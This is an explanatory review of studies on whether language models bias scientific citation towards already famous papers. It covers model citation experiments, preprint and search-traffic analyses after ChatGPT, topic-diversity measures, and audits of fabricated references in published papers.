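If people already cite papers in proportion to their past citations, the ratio between a leading paper's citations and a less-cited paper's grows only if models favour the leading paper more than people do, as the experiments on generated references suggest. Even then, the effect could be hard to see at first. If only a tenth of new citations follow this stronger preference and the rest stay proportional, the ratio rises from 10 to only 10.4.

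Models could also make some papers famous by favouring the same ones. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 real papers on a single machine-learning topic. The models saw real titles and abstracts but false authors and years, with no citation counts, and could cite at most ten papers. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% when papers were picked at random, and the models largely favoured the same papers.

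Eight experts who chose from some of the same sets showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them made most of the choices. The team leaves open whether the models learned their preference from existing citations or all favour papers that read a certain way. Either way, if many authors asked models what to cite, the favoured papers would gain more citations than the others.

The researchers also repeated the task over twelve rounds, each time adding the papers written by the models to the pool. The preference didn't weaken or strengthen. This didn't test the feedback loop, because cited papers were no more likely to appear in later rounds, and nobody trained a new model on the results.

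### What authors read and cited after ChatGPT

The main evidence against the feedback argument comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). They studied preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

To find authors who used language models, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the wording of the two versions. It used the differences to estimate how much of each later abstract AI had modified, and flagged preprints where the estimate exceeded 10%. An author counted as an adopter from the first flagged preprint onwards. The team then compared how adopters' reference lists changed with how those of authors who had no flagged preprints changed over the same period:

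| Change after adoption | All three | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books cited | +11.9% | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Median age of references, in years | −0.38 | −0.44 | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| Citation impact of the cited works | −2.3% | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% (not significant) |

The team concludes that AI assistance leads scholars to a broader body of knowledge, including less-cited work. The evidence that citation impact didn't rise is stronger than the evidence that it fell. The researchers counted citations as of July 2024 and describe no adjustment for age, although newer references had had less time to collect citations. A ten-year-old paper that gained citations at a steady rate would have about 4% fewer if it were 0.4 years younger, which is roughly the size of the fall on arXiv. In the other two archives, the fall is smaller than this rough estimate,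 so adopters there may have moved slightly towards papers that are well cited for their age.

A second analysis in the supplement to Kusumegi and colleagues' paper compared individual preprints, adjusting for field, team size and the identity of the first and last authors. It found no significant difference in any archive between the citation impact of references in AI-assisted preprints and in other preprints. Both results differ greatly from those of the experiments, where generated references were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as human ones.

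The same study also examined whether people's reading changed after Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The researchers used records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare people who arrived from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after the change. Relative to Google users, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the works they opened had fewer citations and a median age that fell by 0.18 years.

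The visits from Bing come from ordinary searches as well as chatbot answers. The team therefore considers its estimates conservative, since people who never used the chatbot would dilute its effect. But if Microsoft changed Bing's ordinary ranking at about the same time, the estimates would also include the effect of that change.

### Narrower topics and broader reference lists

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, seem to contradict this picture of broadening. They examined 41.3 million natural science papers published from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that had applied AI. They mapped the papers so that similar subjects lay close together, then measured the width of the area covered by equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers. The AI papers covered an area 4.63%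 narrower. Citations to them were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for the other papers.

Most of this research predates chatbots. The team dates the generative era from 2023, and common methods in the AI papers include older statistical techniques and neural networks for analysing data. Its results for the generative era are consistent with those for earlier periods, but the team calls them preliminary.

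The narrowing also probably has little to do with popularity bias in language models. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used AI disproportionately on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's earlier impact was almost unrelated to AI use. They studied which problems scientists work on with AI, whereas the preprint study examined the references in papers written with AI's help. A biologist could use AI to study a crowded topic and still cite obscure papers on it.

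A study from August 2026 found both patterns in the same papers. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, examined 69,209 papers in health informatics. The AI-assisted ones covered fewer topics themselves than other papers from the same period, but they cited more references, and those references covered a wider range of topics. The team measured that range with Rao-Stirling diversity, whose standard form is:

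diversity = Σ *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of the references on two different topics, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the topics, and the sum counts each pair twice. If half the references are about lichens and half are about glaciers, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2, the diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Replacing the glacier papers with medical papers, at a distance of 0.8 from the lichen papers, raises the diversity to 0.4.

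This formula does not factor in fame. A list containing only the most famous paper from each of ten distant subjects would score very highly, so a more diverse list can still have a strong popularity bias. Feng and colleagues also caution that a broader bibliography can include papers only loosely connected to the argument.

### Fabricated references in published papers

People rarely invent a paper's title by accident, so an unusual number of fabricated references suggests that authors copied references from a model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from the three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. Even before ChatGPT, some references could not be matched to a real paper because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the rise above that earlier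 rate as fabrication.

By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have an estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. Most of the growth came from papers with a few unmatched references among many real ones. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same pattern at AI and computer security conferences, where about 1% of papers contained an invalid citation and 88.7% of those papers contained only one.

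Checks before publication stop few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

The audit also found that authors listed on the invented references were less likely than those on real references to match anyone with a publication record. When a name on an invented arXiv reference did match a real researcher working on a related subject, that researcher had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed on real references from the same month and field. Chance could explain some of this difference, because an invented name may be more likely to match someone who has published a lot on the subject.

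A fabricated reference adds nothing to any real paper's citation count, so its direct effect on which work becomes famous is probably small. The real references in the same paper matter more, because some of them probably came from the same model. Zhao and colleagues compared these real references with those in other papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists, and found that they also tended to be to work by more productive and more highly cited authors. The team calls this evidence suggestive, and it is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that the bias has reached the published record.

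Inexperience is another plausible explanation, since newcomers may rely on well-known authors whether or not they use a model. On arXiv, papers with fabricated references had last authors who had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than last authors in a comparison group. The matching described for the reference lists doesn't include experience. Comparing each author's reference lists before and after they started using a model would address this.

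This audit and the *Science* study point in opposite directions, though four researchers worked on both. One measured the standing of the cited authors, and the other measured the citation counts of the cited papers. The *Science* study included everyone whose abstracts looked AI-assisted, while the audit selected papers whose authors had missed a fake reference.

### Why experiments and published papers disagree

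One possible reason is that authors filter what models suggest. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), several of the researchers interviewed said they checked AI output against the original publications or other tools. One had stopped using AI to find literature because it invented too many sources. But filtering doesn't necessarily remove the bias, since checking only whether papers exist tends to keep the famous ones. An expert who checks for relevance might reject an overused review, or might have cited it without the model's suggestion.

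The fabrication rates allow a rough estimate of how many of the references in papers were suggested by models. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented at least 19.9% of the references they generated. If authors caught none of the fakes, a fabrication rate of 0.39% on arXiv would mean that about 2% of all references came from models and 1.6% were real papers suggested by them. If each of these real papers was three times as highly cited as the paper it replaced, the impact of the whole list would rise by only 1.8% (3<sup>0.016</sup> ≈ 1.018), using the *Science* study's measure, which averages the logarithms of citation counts. If authors caught half the fakes, the rise would be about 3.5%.

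A shift towards newer papers could easily hide a change of that size. But the true share of suggested papers could be much larger, because models that search invent fewer references and so leave fewer traces.

Models that search may also suggest different papers than models that rely on memory. Many of the experiments tested references written from memory, whereas Bing's chatbot could look papers up. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), five AI tools searched for 102 known articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, and found recent articles more often than older ones. Tools with this tendency would make reference lists younger and less highly cited, as Kusumegi and colleagues found. The test covered only one topic, and some websites blocked the tools' requests, which may have affected older and newer articles differently.

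People who adopt AI may have cited differently before they adopted it. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) compared authors it classed as resistant with other authors. Before 2023, the share of references to papers up to seven years old was already 2.0 percentage points lower in the resistant group. By 2025–2026, the gap had grown to 6.4 points. Chatbots could have caused the later widening but not the early gap.

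A paper's subject also affects the age of its references, and research on AI draws on a young literature. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) studied economics working papers and found that 19.3% of those disclosing AI use mentioned AI in the title or abstract, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Without the papers that mentioned AI, the gap in reference age between the two groups shrank to 0.54 years (standard error 0.32), so it could be zero.

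Kusumegi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing adopters with their own earlier work and excluding the main AI categories on arXiv. Their method can't rule out the effects of other changes around the time of adoption. For example, a physicist who starts a project in a new field might begin citing newer papers and using a chatbot in the same month.

Differences between adopters and other authors are a good reason to doubt the exact size of the changes. They are a weaker explanation for the lack of popularity bias, because adopters would have had to move towards less-cited work for some other reason, and by just enough to cancel the model's influence.

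Timing is a stronger explanation. The preprint data end in June 2024, about when the steepest rise in fabricated references began. Zhao and colleagues note that authors were already using AI for writing in 2023, and suggest that they began using it for references once AI tools could search for and assemble citations. If so, many early adopters used a model to polish their English and found their references in the usual way. The preprint study would then provide little evidence about researchers who now hand the whole literature search to an agent.

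Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, traced 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most earlier trends continued. Computer science had been growing less diverse in its topics since well before ChatGPT, and the decline slowed slightly after 2021. Health and life sciences seemed to lose diversity faster after 2022, but most of that apparent change came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. The average number of references per paper kept rising, with faster growth in health and life sciences. The team didn't measure how highly cited those references were, so they could have missed an increase in popularity bias.

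Simply comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT could also make chatbots seem responsible for a change that began earlier. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared passages from about 26,000 papers with a fixed-size sample of recent work. The share of text that closely resembled earlier papers was stable until 2020, then rose from 0.43% to 1.34% in 2025. The rise began in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. Only 5.3% of the matched pairs of papers had a detectable citation between them, so changes in citation explain almost none of the rise.

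A full cycle of the feedback loop takes years, because authors have to write and publish their papers before developers can train new models on them. Even data from 2025 can show little more than the first step, in which authors accept or reject a model's suggestions.
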